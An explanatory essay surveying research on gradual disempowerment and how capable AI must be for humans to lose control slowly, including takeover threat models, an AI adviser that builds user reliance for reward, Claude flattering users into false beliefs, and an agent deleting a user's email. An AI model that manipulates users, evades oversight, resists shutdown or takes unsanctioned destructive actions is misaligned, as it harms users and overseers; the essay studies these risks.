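# How capable AI must be for humans to lose control gradually

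## Slow loss of human control and the question of how capable AI must be

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them, without any single seizure of power. People might still hold every office in a country where this had fully happened. A minister might rely on separate AI systems to explain the existing law, draft a new bill and advise on whether to sign it. A bank manager might approve the loans that the software recommends because the last manager who overrode it lost money and was fired. Judges, editors and school principals would keep their titles and salaries, and elections would take place on schedule. But few of these people would have any practical way to get a different outcome if they wanted one.

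The example of the minister comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which set out the idea and describes politicians who are nominally in charge while AI advises them, writes their laws and interprets those laws for them. Nobody need have chosen this outcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes it as the result of many small decisions, each of which looks reasonable and saves somebody time or money. By October 2026, CBS News had brought the idea to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

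Researchers usually contrast gradual disempowerment with sudden takeover, in which AI systems quickly seize decisive power over humanity against human resistance. In the standard takeover scenario, an AI system has goals its makers never intended and hides them until it is strong enough to act. Slow failure is the broader term for any AI catastrophe that builds over years with no clear moment of defeat. The AI researcher Paul Christiano outlined an early version in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Gradual disempowerment is now the best-known kind of slow failure.

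The word "lasting" matters in the definition because people delegate all the time. A company that hires an accountant hands over some decisions, but it can take them back by hiring another accountant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it.

How badly people fare is a separate question. Under relative disempowerment, they stay well off but control a shrinking share of what happens. If wages fell to almost nothing, for example, a family might live on a state payment that grew every year and eat better than its grandparents did, while most investment went into computing centers that served no purpose any person chose. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists in some ways produce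 more elaborate work for a wider audience than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even their basic needs. AI-run firms, which get more out of an acre or a kilowatt-hour than a farmer can, have now bid up the price of land and energy until the same family's payment no longer covers food, even though the economy is still rich by the headline figures. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. They concede that relative disempowerment might leave quality of life no lower than today, but they still consider it an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. The two outcomes may not require the same AI. Running an economy while people live on an allowance requires AI that can do the work. Outbidding a family for farmland also requires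 that AI systems, or the firms that run on them, have money and legal rights.

### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI by an international group of experts, makes a related distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems themselves behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions, that they gradually lose control. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes two ways this passive loss could happen. Decisions may become too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or people may trust the systems so strongly that they stop checking them.

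Sudden takeover is an active loss of control, while gradual disempowerment in its pure form is passive. The two could still overlap, since a deceptive system could well appear in an economy where people have already handed most decisions to AI.

The 2026 edition lists abilities that AI would probably need for active loss of control, including carrying out long plans without help, deceiving people, inferring what people believe and want, recognizing when it is being tested, evading oversight, persuading people, and copying itself to new machines. Experts disagree about which combination of abilities is needed, and at what level. For passive loss of control, the report points to its section on human autonomy, where the evidence is mostly about people. It includes one clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumors on their own after several months of using AI-assisted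 diagnosis.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes the principle that what humans can no longer do deserves more attention than what AI can do. This suits gradual loss of control better than a checklist of dangerous AI abilities does. The checklist is still relevant, because people mostly stop doing things when something else does them well enough, and how well an AI does them depends on its abilities.

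Researchers also differ on which kind deserves more worry. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on AI that seeks power, arguing that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. Passive loss can also be hard to reverse, even if no machine resists, because switching one off could stop food deliveries, for example. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes livelihoods coming to depend on automated processes that nobody can easily unwind, while people lose the skills they would need to take over again.

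### Does the slow route need superintelligence?

Stories of sudden takeover usually feature superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Gradual loss of control may also require superintelligence, or it may require only AI that replaces people at scale. If it does require superintelligence, tests for extreme abilities should give some warning. But if cheap, adequate AI is enough, the process could be well under way while those tests show no extreme abilities.

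The literature is unclear about how capable AI must be. Kulveit and colleagues write of "more competitive" machine alternatives to people in almost all the roles society depends on, which could mean cheaper, better, or both. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, restates their account as AI systems becoming more capable than human experts across many connected domains. That is a much higher standard than being cheaper than an average employee.

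Chin's (2025) *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies six kinds of catastrophe along seven dimensions, but it also does not settle how capable AI must be for humans to lose control gradually. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is AI with superintelligent capabilities. For gradual loss, it is only AI with general capabilities, which displaces human labor until people lose their autonomy. Chin lists "competency" as "variable" for gradual loss, although the summary table at the end of the paper lists it as "competent". Neither entry sets a level of ability, because the dimension describes whether harm comes from AI succeeding at something people do not want or failing at something they do want. "Variable" means that the dimension is not central to the risk.

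Chin compares gradual loss of human control to the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values before prices rebounded, all in less than half an hour. Over the preceding years, trading had shifted to programs that could do little else. The crash is some evidence that relying heavily on narrow software can produce events nobody intended. It is weak evidence about disempowerment, because the market recovered quickly and disempowerment, by definition, lasts.

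### Competitiveness, reliability and breadth

"Capable enough" covers three separate thresholds, and AI could meet some without meeting others. Competitiveness means that AI does a task at a lower total cost than a person, including the cost of checking its work and of its mistakes. Reliability is how often AI does a task correctly, and how predictable and visible its failures are. Breadth is the share of all the tasks people do at which AI is competitive.

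The work of an insurance claims handler illustrates the differences. All figures except the price of the AI are illustrative. The handler reads a claim for a burst pipe, checks it against the policy, asks for photographs and a plumber's invoice, decides what to pay and writes to the customer. The handler's time costs $40 per claim. One decision in a hundred is wrong and costs $500 to correct, which adds an average of $5 per claim and brings the insurer's handling cost to $45.

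Claude Fable 5.2, among the strongest public models, costs $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If a claim takes 100,000 tokens of reading and 10,000 of writing, the model costs $1.20. Suppose a person then spends $15 of working time checking each decision, and two decisions in a hundred are still wrong, twice the handler's rate. Those errors add an average of $10 per claim, which brings the total to $26.20. The AI is competitive even though it makes more mistakes than the person it replaces.

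In a disputed house fire, a wrong decision ends in court and costs $5,000. With everything else unchanged, the handler costs $90 per claim and the model costs $116.20, so the handler keeps the work.

In the burst-pipe example, the insurer has cut its costs but still pays someone to look at every claim. Dropping the checker would save up to another $15, but whether that is wise depends on how predictable the model's errors are as well as how rare. If the model fails mainly on handwritten invoices, the insurer can send those to a person. If it fails at random and writes a fluent, plausible letter each time, the insurer learns of the errors only when customers complain, which some never do.

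Keeping a person to check the AI's work also doesn't guarantee that its errors will be corrected. The 2026 safety report cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labeling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favorably. If reviewers in a claims department behaved this way, the AI would in effect decide claims even though a person was assigned to check them.

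An AI system can also be reliable without being competitive. A small insurer might have a system that makes fewer mistakes than its claims handlers, but keep the handlers because connecting the system to thirty years of paper files would cost $2 million, or $100 per claim over 20,000 claims.

Suppose finally that AI is both competitive and reliable at handling burst-pipe claims. The handler loses that work, but the effect on the handler's influence depends on how much other work AI can do competitively. If AI is competitive at claims for pipes, windshields and lost luggage but at little else in the economy, the handler moves to fire claims or another trade, and still earns a wage, pays taxes and can threaten to quit. The handler loses both the wage and the bargaining power that comes with it if AI is competitive at nearly everything the handler could retrain for.

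Real systems show similar mismatches. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. They reached that record by starting in small, sunny, clearly marked zones. By contrast, according to Skorburg, AI agents built on language models have a wide range of abilities, but their reliability lags far behind.

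### AI in late 2026, and four views

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of the evaluation nonprofit METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and METR's November 2026 update showed some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's newest model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Models are weaker at tasks that require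 judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. None of these results shows whether an insurer could safely dismiss the person who checks the claims.

There are four views on how much more than this, if anything, a slow loss of control would require. Kulveit and colleagues hold that AI only needs to outcompete people across most of what society needs done, with no sudden jump in ability and no coordinated attempt to take power. Others think that AI weaker than people can be enough, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes one way this might happen, in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone before any autonomous system does. A third, more demanding view is that a slow loss of control and a takeover require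 equally capable AI. The fourth is that institutions such as laws, firms and working habits determine how much influence people give up, whatever AI is able to do.

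## The view that AI need only outcompete people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud posted *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. A peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year. They argue that people could end up without influence even if every AI system had intent alignment, which means that it tries to do what its developer or user wants.

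### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that governments, markets and other large systems broadly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees that they will. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly supports their argument but finds even this claim generous. He thinks these systems often serve people terribly, and that people get by because there is enough surplus to absorb the waste.

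The second claim is that people keep these systems working for them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thinking. For example, a government that lets its schools and hospitals fall apart will have fewer engineers and less tax revenue in twenty years, whoever wins the elections in between. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit influence "implicit alignment", and they think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

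Third, both kinds of influence weaken if the systems come to rely less on people. Dockworkers who strike today can stop a port. If the cranes and trucks ran themselves, they could still march and vote, but the port would keep working.

Fourth, AI may follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Duvenaud gives the example of short online video. Viewers regret the hours they spend on it and producers know they are making clickbait, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses the audience. Giving each producer an obedient AI wouldn't fix this, because each would ask it for more clickbait.

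The fifth claim is that problems in one system spread to others. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that have saved money by replacing staff with AI can spend some of it lobbying against such a law. The sixth claim, which is the conclusion, is that if the economy, culture and the state all drift away from what people want at the same time, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually unable to feed themselves.

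Mowshowitz adds an assumption that he thinks the paper leaves unstated: AI systems will increasingly act without an owner's direct control, because owners who insist on approving decisions lose to owners who don't. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who doubted that AI systems in China and America would ever collude against humanity. Mowshowitz points out that the argument involves no collusion, but it does need something like his extra assumption. If owners could keep control without falling far behind competitors, at least they would still decide what the machines were for.

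### Does being needed protect people?

"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours. In his view, Western states have treated their citizens well for the past 200 or 300 years because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth. A state that gets its growth from machines would no longer have that reason to treat its citizens well.

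A state's need for workers does not fully explain how it treats its people. India adopted universal suffrage when most of its adults could not read, so a need for educated workers can hardly explain it. North Korea depends on its people's labor and treats them appallingly, and Duvenaud himself uses it to show how weak popular control of a state can be. Being needed seems to help mainly those who can withhold their work, and even then it sets only a minimum standard of treatment, which can be very low.

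The closest thing to a real test is the rentier state, which lives on oil or another natural resource instead of on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use such states to show what can happen when a government doesn't need the public to fund it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison to a government funded by AI taxes, and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries with large oil incomes where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent heavily on public jobs and services. Saudi citizens are on average fairly well off, but they cannot vote their government out. This is close to relative disempowerment, and it suggests that a state can stop depending on its citizens' taxes without leaving them poor.

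Being needed also gives people little power in the Gulf states, where foreign workers do most of the private-sector work but have almost no political influence. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one. But Norway still needs its nurses and engineers and still taxes their wages, so neither it nor any other country has faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

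### What AI must do in the economy, culture and the state

For the economic part of the process to begin, AI only has to be competitive at some paid work, because companies that use it can then undercut those that don't. AI would have to be much more capable to make people unemployable. The standard reason to doubt that this would happen is comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, it can be profitable to leave people the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest and use the machines elsewhere. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks the hassle of employing people would outweigh the benefit. Suppose a translator's work is worth $4 an hour to a company, but supervising the translator and waiting for the result costs the company $5. The company would lose money even if the translator worked for free. Duvenaud compares such workers to 12-year-olds, whom companies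 would not want even at a dollar an hour.

The translator's job is at risk only because machines are already so good that waiting for a person is expensive. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that machines might have to be significantly better than humans before people could not get jobs at all. He said they could eventually be far faster, far more reliable, and cheaper than the food needed to keep a person alive. Duvenaud agreed.

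Wages are also not the only source of economic power. Tom Davidson notes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a small fraction of people would still own capital that earns a significant income. In the interview excerpts that Wiblin published, Duvenaud responds to this kind of point that England's aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admits that he has no decisive argument against human owners keeping some small rent forever.

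Culture is the area where AI needs the least ability to outcompete people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI-made stories, songs and pictures can spread because they are cheap and personal, even while the best human work is still better. A parent who wants a bedtime story about the family's own dog can have one in seconds, and it doesn't have to be as good as a classic. AI can also shape culture through chatbot conversations, which require little ability. Duvenaud notes that people used to fight over Wikipedia articles to set the accepted account of a controversy, and that ChatGPT's framing of a topic may now set the default answer.

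Duvenaud also expects AI systems to develop a culture by talking directly to each other, which is a bigger step because it requires agents with their own beliefs and point of view. Harmful customs used to be kept in check because groups that followed them tended to die out. The Cathars, a Christian sect that in his telling rejected both violence and sex, did not last. A culture carried mainly by machines could harm people without dying out in the same way. But none of this follows from cheap bedtime stories alone, because parents still choose the stories and have influence even when they choose badly.

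Of the three, the state needs the most capable AI before it can do without people, because much of its dependence on them runs through the economy. A government can live on taxes from AI only after AI does a large part of the paid work. It also needs AI that can draft, advise and administer, and it still depends on people for as long as human police and soldiers can refuse an order. Mowshowitz thinks the link between taxes and representation matters less than the paper suggests, and people's ability to strike, rebel or not turn up matters more. If he is right, the public would keep much of its hold on the state even after software replaced tax-paying office workers.

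Much resistance could remain even in Duvenaud's own scenario, where 30% or 40% of people have no job and plenty of free time, live on state payments and campaign for a larger share. Wiblin saw a tension, since these people would have more time than ever to make trouble, and AI to help them. Duvenaud answered that this is why governments would restrict their freedoms. That may be so, but cheap AI does not guarantee that a government would succeed in cracking down on a third of its population.

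People might see this coming, since they would have AI advisers of their own. Duvenaud calls these advisers the biggest reason for hope, but he worries that everyone can see a disaster approaching and still fail to coordinate against it, as happened before the First World War. He also worries that governments may keep the most loyal and capable systems for themselves, while the public gets versions that refuse to help organize an effective protest.

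### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes an earlier, similar story in which technology companies start to sell management software. The software studies a company's cash flow, workflows and messages, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and even settle conflicts between employees, so they let it do nearly all of the managers' work. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind.

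The most automated companies make deals faster and increasingly trade with each other in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. Robotic factories join them, and together they form a "production web" that can run without outside inputs. One company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the human workers in the web have left with generous retirement packages. The companies stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions.

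Consumers do very well for a while because goods are plentiful and cheap. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, even though their own boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they cannot shut down the companies' facilities, which are well defended and supply their basic needs. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but the machines don't.

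Critch tells the story several ways to show that the order of events hardly matters. Engineers can lose their jobs before managers do. Banks can automate instead of being bypassed. Governments can demand detailed reports, but then countries with looser rules attract the companies and start to boom. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people take the lead, and somebody wanders off and catches up, but the group still gets there. In the production web, the pressure to produce more keeps the process going.

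Competition could lead people to give up control even if AI is obedient. A board might notice that its regular meetings with an automated chief executive are slowing the company down, and tell the program to stop asking for approval. It might do this while wishing that all other boards would keep their meetings.

In the story, the management software needs language, planning, and enough understanding of people to handle office disputes. The web as a whole also needs automated negotiators, software engineers that improve the software itself, robots that can build almost anything from raw materials, and enough speed to outpace regulators. Managers can start losing influence with only the first few of these capabilities, but the web needs the robots to operate without people altogether.

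The story also assumes a very efficient economy. One reader, reviewing the essay, objects that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel against automation. Such delays would slow the production web, but they would stop it only if they lasted or led to new rules.

### Efficiency and autonomy

The more recent *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (Ngo, 2026) gives reasons to think that ordinary cost savings can erode autonomy even without AI. Ngo defines autonomy as roughly the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you. His five cases are prediction markets, land value taxes, higher education, free trade and the future of AI.

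Free trade offers a historical analogy. American companies moved manufacturing abroad because it was cheaper, and according to Ngo, even most of the US military's supply chains now depend on Chinese production. Each purchase could make sense to the buyer while the country lost the ability to manage without its rival. Chinese factories only had to offer a better deal on enough things for long enough, even if American ones were still better at some things. Kulveit and colleagues think AI has to do something very similar for humans to lose control gradually.

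The parallel is weaker for a lasting loss of control. The United States still has engineers, land and a government able to pay for new factories, so it could regain much of its independence at a high price. Ngo offers the cases as ideas that readers may be missing and does not consider any of them decisive.

Ngo's discussion of land value taxes is relevant to how people might fare later. Many economists like these taxes because nobody can respond by producing less land. Ngo imagines a community center that owns its building and has very little income. Under a land value tax, it would owe as much as a business on the same site, and might have to move or close. Duvenaud describes a similar threat to a family that lives comfortably on an acre of land in an AI-run economy. Others come to consider the family "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support perhaps millions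 of virtual beings.

### Does the argument need no jump in ability?

Kulveit and colleagues hold that even incremental progress in AI creates a substantial risk. "Incremental" describes only the size of each step, however, and AI that improves a little every month for ten years may end up far ahead of any person. *Why do we need social singularity?* finds that gradual accounts generally assume uninterrupted technical progress.

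The argument's supporters often have very capable AI in mind. The scenario Wiblin put to Duvenaud begins with AI at or above the human level. Mowshowitz assumes that AI is ahead of people by a growing margin in essentially every domain, and often writes of superintelligence. In the later stages described in the original paper, decisions are too fast and too complex for people to follow. Speed alone doesn't require very capable AI, since simple trading programs have been too fast for people for years. But decisions too complex for any human expert to follow, across a whole economy, suggest AI much more capable than a cheap replacement for a clerk.

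Duvenaud's timeline also suggests that AI would have to do more than undercut office workers on price. In Wiblin's excerpts, he says the early period probably looks very good for the average person, as nearly everything becomes cheaper and better. The frightening phase comes later, after the machine economy has doubled enough times that land or energy becomes scarce. He has in mind an economy perhaps hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, which cheaper office work alone could hardly produce.

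The AI that starts to displace people may be much weaker than the AI that makes their loss of influence permanent. If AI stopped improving once it began to displace people, wages might fall and many people might lose their jobs, but human officials, soldiers and engineers could still change course. The loss of influence would become permanent only if AI kept improving or people became less able to take their work back.

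People could well become less able as their skills fade, which is why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks whether delegation is still reversible in practice. A hospital may have the legal right to switch off its AI scheduling system but no staff left who know how to run the wards without it. The loss of control then becomes hard to reverse even though the AI has not improved. Hospitals can prepare for this by keeping trained staff and practicing the switch to manual operation.

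*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a computer simulation to explore how quickly people might lose such skills, scoring both AI and human ability from 0 to 1. Human ability stays above 0.80 while AI ability is below 0.80, but it falls to 0.16 by the time AI ability reaches 0.90, because losing some skill leads to losing more. If real societies behaved like this, a small improvement in AI could do lasting damage, which would support the view that no jump is necessary. The simulation shows that a sharp threshold is possible but doesn't indicate where one might be, because the result depends on assumed values for things such as social pressure to adopt AI, and no real system corresponds to a score of 0.85 or 0.90.

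People could also lose control permanently long before the worst harm occurs. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by the researcher known as Davidad that people might irrecoverably lose control within one to five years, through economic competition or psychological manipulation, while extinction was still 10 to 20 years away because robotics is hard. On this view, the permanent loss of control could happen during the period that Duvenaud expects to feel comfortable. The forecast is one person's guess, but it shows why good living standards would be poor evidence that people could still change course.

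The argument strongly supports the claim that AI can begin to displace people without a sudden advance or a plot by machines. Its support is weaker for the claim that displacement by AI that is merely cheaper than people would become permanent, because people would have some time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to keep people from using that time, since any country or company that holds back falls behind. This prediction is about how people behave under pressure, so measuring AI's abilities cannot settle it.

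Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment, perhaps until machines do much of the military's work, and then a coup or some other much faster loss of power before the slow process is complete.

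## The view that AI weaker than people can be enough

Kulveit and colleagues have in mind AI that outcompetes people at most of the work society needs. But some researchers think AI too weak to replace most workers could still do lasting damage, because many small harms add up or because people rely on it more than they should.

### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence using up the world's resources to pursue a goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that weaken society over the years, until an event triggers a collapse. She compares this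 to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

In the accumulative version, no single system threatens humanity by itself. The damage builds slowly until society breaks down, whereas in gradual disempowerment society may keep running smoothly without much human influence.

Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario takes place in 2040. Propagandists use AI to tailor lies to each person, and fake videos are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals take over smart refrigerators and mirrors and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens, who begin to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people distrust each other too much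 to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Manipulation, surveillance and the loss of rights require only present-day AI. Propagandists can already make convincing fake videos, and some of Kasirzadeh's examples of surveillance, such as phone hacking in Greece and Poland, relied on spyware that hardly needed AI. For insecurity, the capability required depends on the attack. Present-day AI can help criminals break into a badly protected smart refrigerator, but it is much harder to take down power grids on three continents at once or to guide people with little expertise through making a new pathogen.

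The economic part of the scenario requires the most capable AI. In it, new jobs never replace the old ones, because AI systems handle their own maintenance, optimization and even creative development. Such AI would be competitive across a large part of the economy, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Without the job losses, the scenario could happen with weaker AI, but fewer desperate people would be on the streets when the power went out.

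It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity by saying that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. That explains why a collapse would spread, but not why people couldn't recover. Most economies were growing again the year after the first lockdowns. *Why do we need social singularity?* adds that all the feedback in the scenario makes things worse, as if nobody would resist. The blackouts would also shut down much of the AI, which might leave people poor and in danger but back in control of what remained.

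### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Harm could also build up through one person's everyday use of AI. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that this deserves sustained attention, though it uses social media as a guide to what to look for, not as proof that AI has the same effects. *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), by Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, offers more direct evidence. It analyzes 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from December 12 to 19, 2025.

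The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, a woman might ask Claude whether her partner is manipulative. If Claude simply agrees, she may come to believe something false about him. If it tells her to put self-protection first, she may adopt a priority she doesn't really hold. If it drafts an angry message and she sends it, she may do something she wouldn't otherwise have done. Transcripts rarely show what people value or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these results.

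A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as routine coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion counted as severe distortion of beliefs, for example, and severe distortion of actions meant that a user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. The researchers read summaries of common patterns instead of the private conversations themselves. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

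| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential varied widely by subject. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health, about 5% for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

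These rates are rough. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Moderate distortion of actions was about 50 times as common as severe distortion, so if Opus rated even a few moderate conversations one level too high, it would noticeably inflate the severe rate.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. In another 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot.

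None of this required much ability from Claude. It distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with people too eagerly, and it rarely made things up. Users typically asked for the verdicts and scripts and seldom pushed back. This is good evidence that AI can weaken people's judgment without being smarter than they are.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its model only on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Anthropic also uses preference models, which score possible replies during training. On 360 artificial conversations, a standard preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies very much.

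The problem may be growing. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the increase may partly reflect a change in who leaves ratings. Better models also give users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

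The study measures effects on individuals, one conversation at a time, and cannot show whether societies are losing control. It has no comparison group of people who asked a friend instead, and friends can also agree too eagerly. Somebody who gets bad advice about a breakup can still work, vote and go on strike. A society could also lose control even if hardly anyone was disempowered in the study's sense. Officials with accurate beliefs might hand over one decision after another until nobody remembered how to make them. The study does not count lost skills as disempowering in themselves, and gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

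Most of the evidence also comes from a company studying its own product. Anthropic acknowledges that analyses published by AI labs often answer the lab's questions rather than those outside researchers would ask. But its team published the rating instructions, so other companies could run the same study on their own chatbots.

### An adviser that encourages reliance

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how a person's reliance on an AI grows over time, which single conversations cannot show. The AI in the model can only give advice. In each round, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done without it. The share of advice they follow rises when the AI sends messages that encourage reliance, and can fall when the messages stop. Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's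 directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone.

In the model, the AI's reward is the user's approval, and people who rely on an adviser more rate the same answer more highly. A message that builds reliance may therefore lower approval now but raise it later. In one example, such a message lowers approval by 0.1 points immediately and moves a new user 1% of the way to full reliance, while approval counts for 5% less with each round of delay. The later gain is about 0.097 points over a 15-round session and about 0.102 points over 16 rounds, so sending the message increases the AI's total reward only in the longer session.

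Oberman's disempowerment index compares what a person could have achieved alone at the start with what they can achieve now, given where the advice has led them and how much of it they still follow. It measures both against the person's original goals. Suppose a student would practice the piano every evening on her own, but an adviser always suggests television. If she follows the advice on three evenings out of ten, she loses 30% of what she could have achieved. The index can also show a gain when the advice is good.

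Oberman concludes that the dangerous capability is persistence, not intelligence. The model supports this only in part, because it assumes that the AI finds the best long-term strategy. A fairly simple system might find that strategy by trial and error on user ratings, but the model doesn't show this. The model also leaves out people who use advice to come up with a better plan of their own. Only data on real users could show whether reliance grows as the model assumes.

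### Incompetent human responses

How capable a dangerous AI must be also depends on how well people respond to it. Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, argues that most stories of artificial superintelligence (ASI) assume the AI must defeat a reasonably competent civilization. He expects a much less competent response. A lab might skip a safety technique because it adds 2% to costs, a government might order a company to turn off its safety measures, and some people might openly help an AI that was plainly harmful.

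His evidence includes a bug at OpenAI that reversed a model's reward signal, so that training pushed it toward sexually explicit text. The team was asleep and noticed only after the training run had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment had to run to her computer to stop an AI agent from deleting her email.

These incidents were small, so they are a poor guide to what governments would do if AI started killing people, though carelessness does make things easier for a dangerous AI. Kendiukhov also isn't describing AI weaker than people. The systems he has in mind are slightly above human level in the relevant fields, and he imagines them helping to develop a "supervirus". His argument lowers the capability required only from superintelligence to roughly the level of a human expert. One commenter replied that a disaster caused by such systems might destroy chip factories or research labs,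 which would stop AI development while leaving some people alive.

### Can people switch weak AI off?

The main objection to this view is that people can switch weak AI off and regain any influence they have lost. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2026) evaluates a similar argument, the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". An AI that is worse than people at planning and persuasion will struggle to stop them from turning it off. If it is also worse at the work it was given, people can take that work back and do it better. Some harms would remain after the shutdown, such as the spread of a pathogen the AI had helped design, but people would still control how they responded.

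The usual reply is that people come to depend on AI, as in the hospital that has no staff left who can run its wards without it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists "enfeeblement" among its accumulative risks. One of Oberman's remedies is to wipe the adviser's memory often enough to remove its incentive to build reliance, but he finds that this doesn't restore skills the person has lost or undo the effects of past advice.

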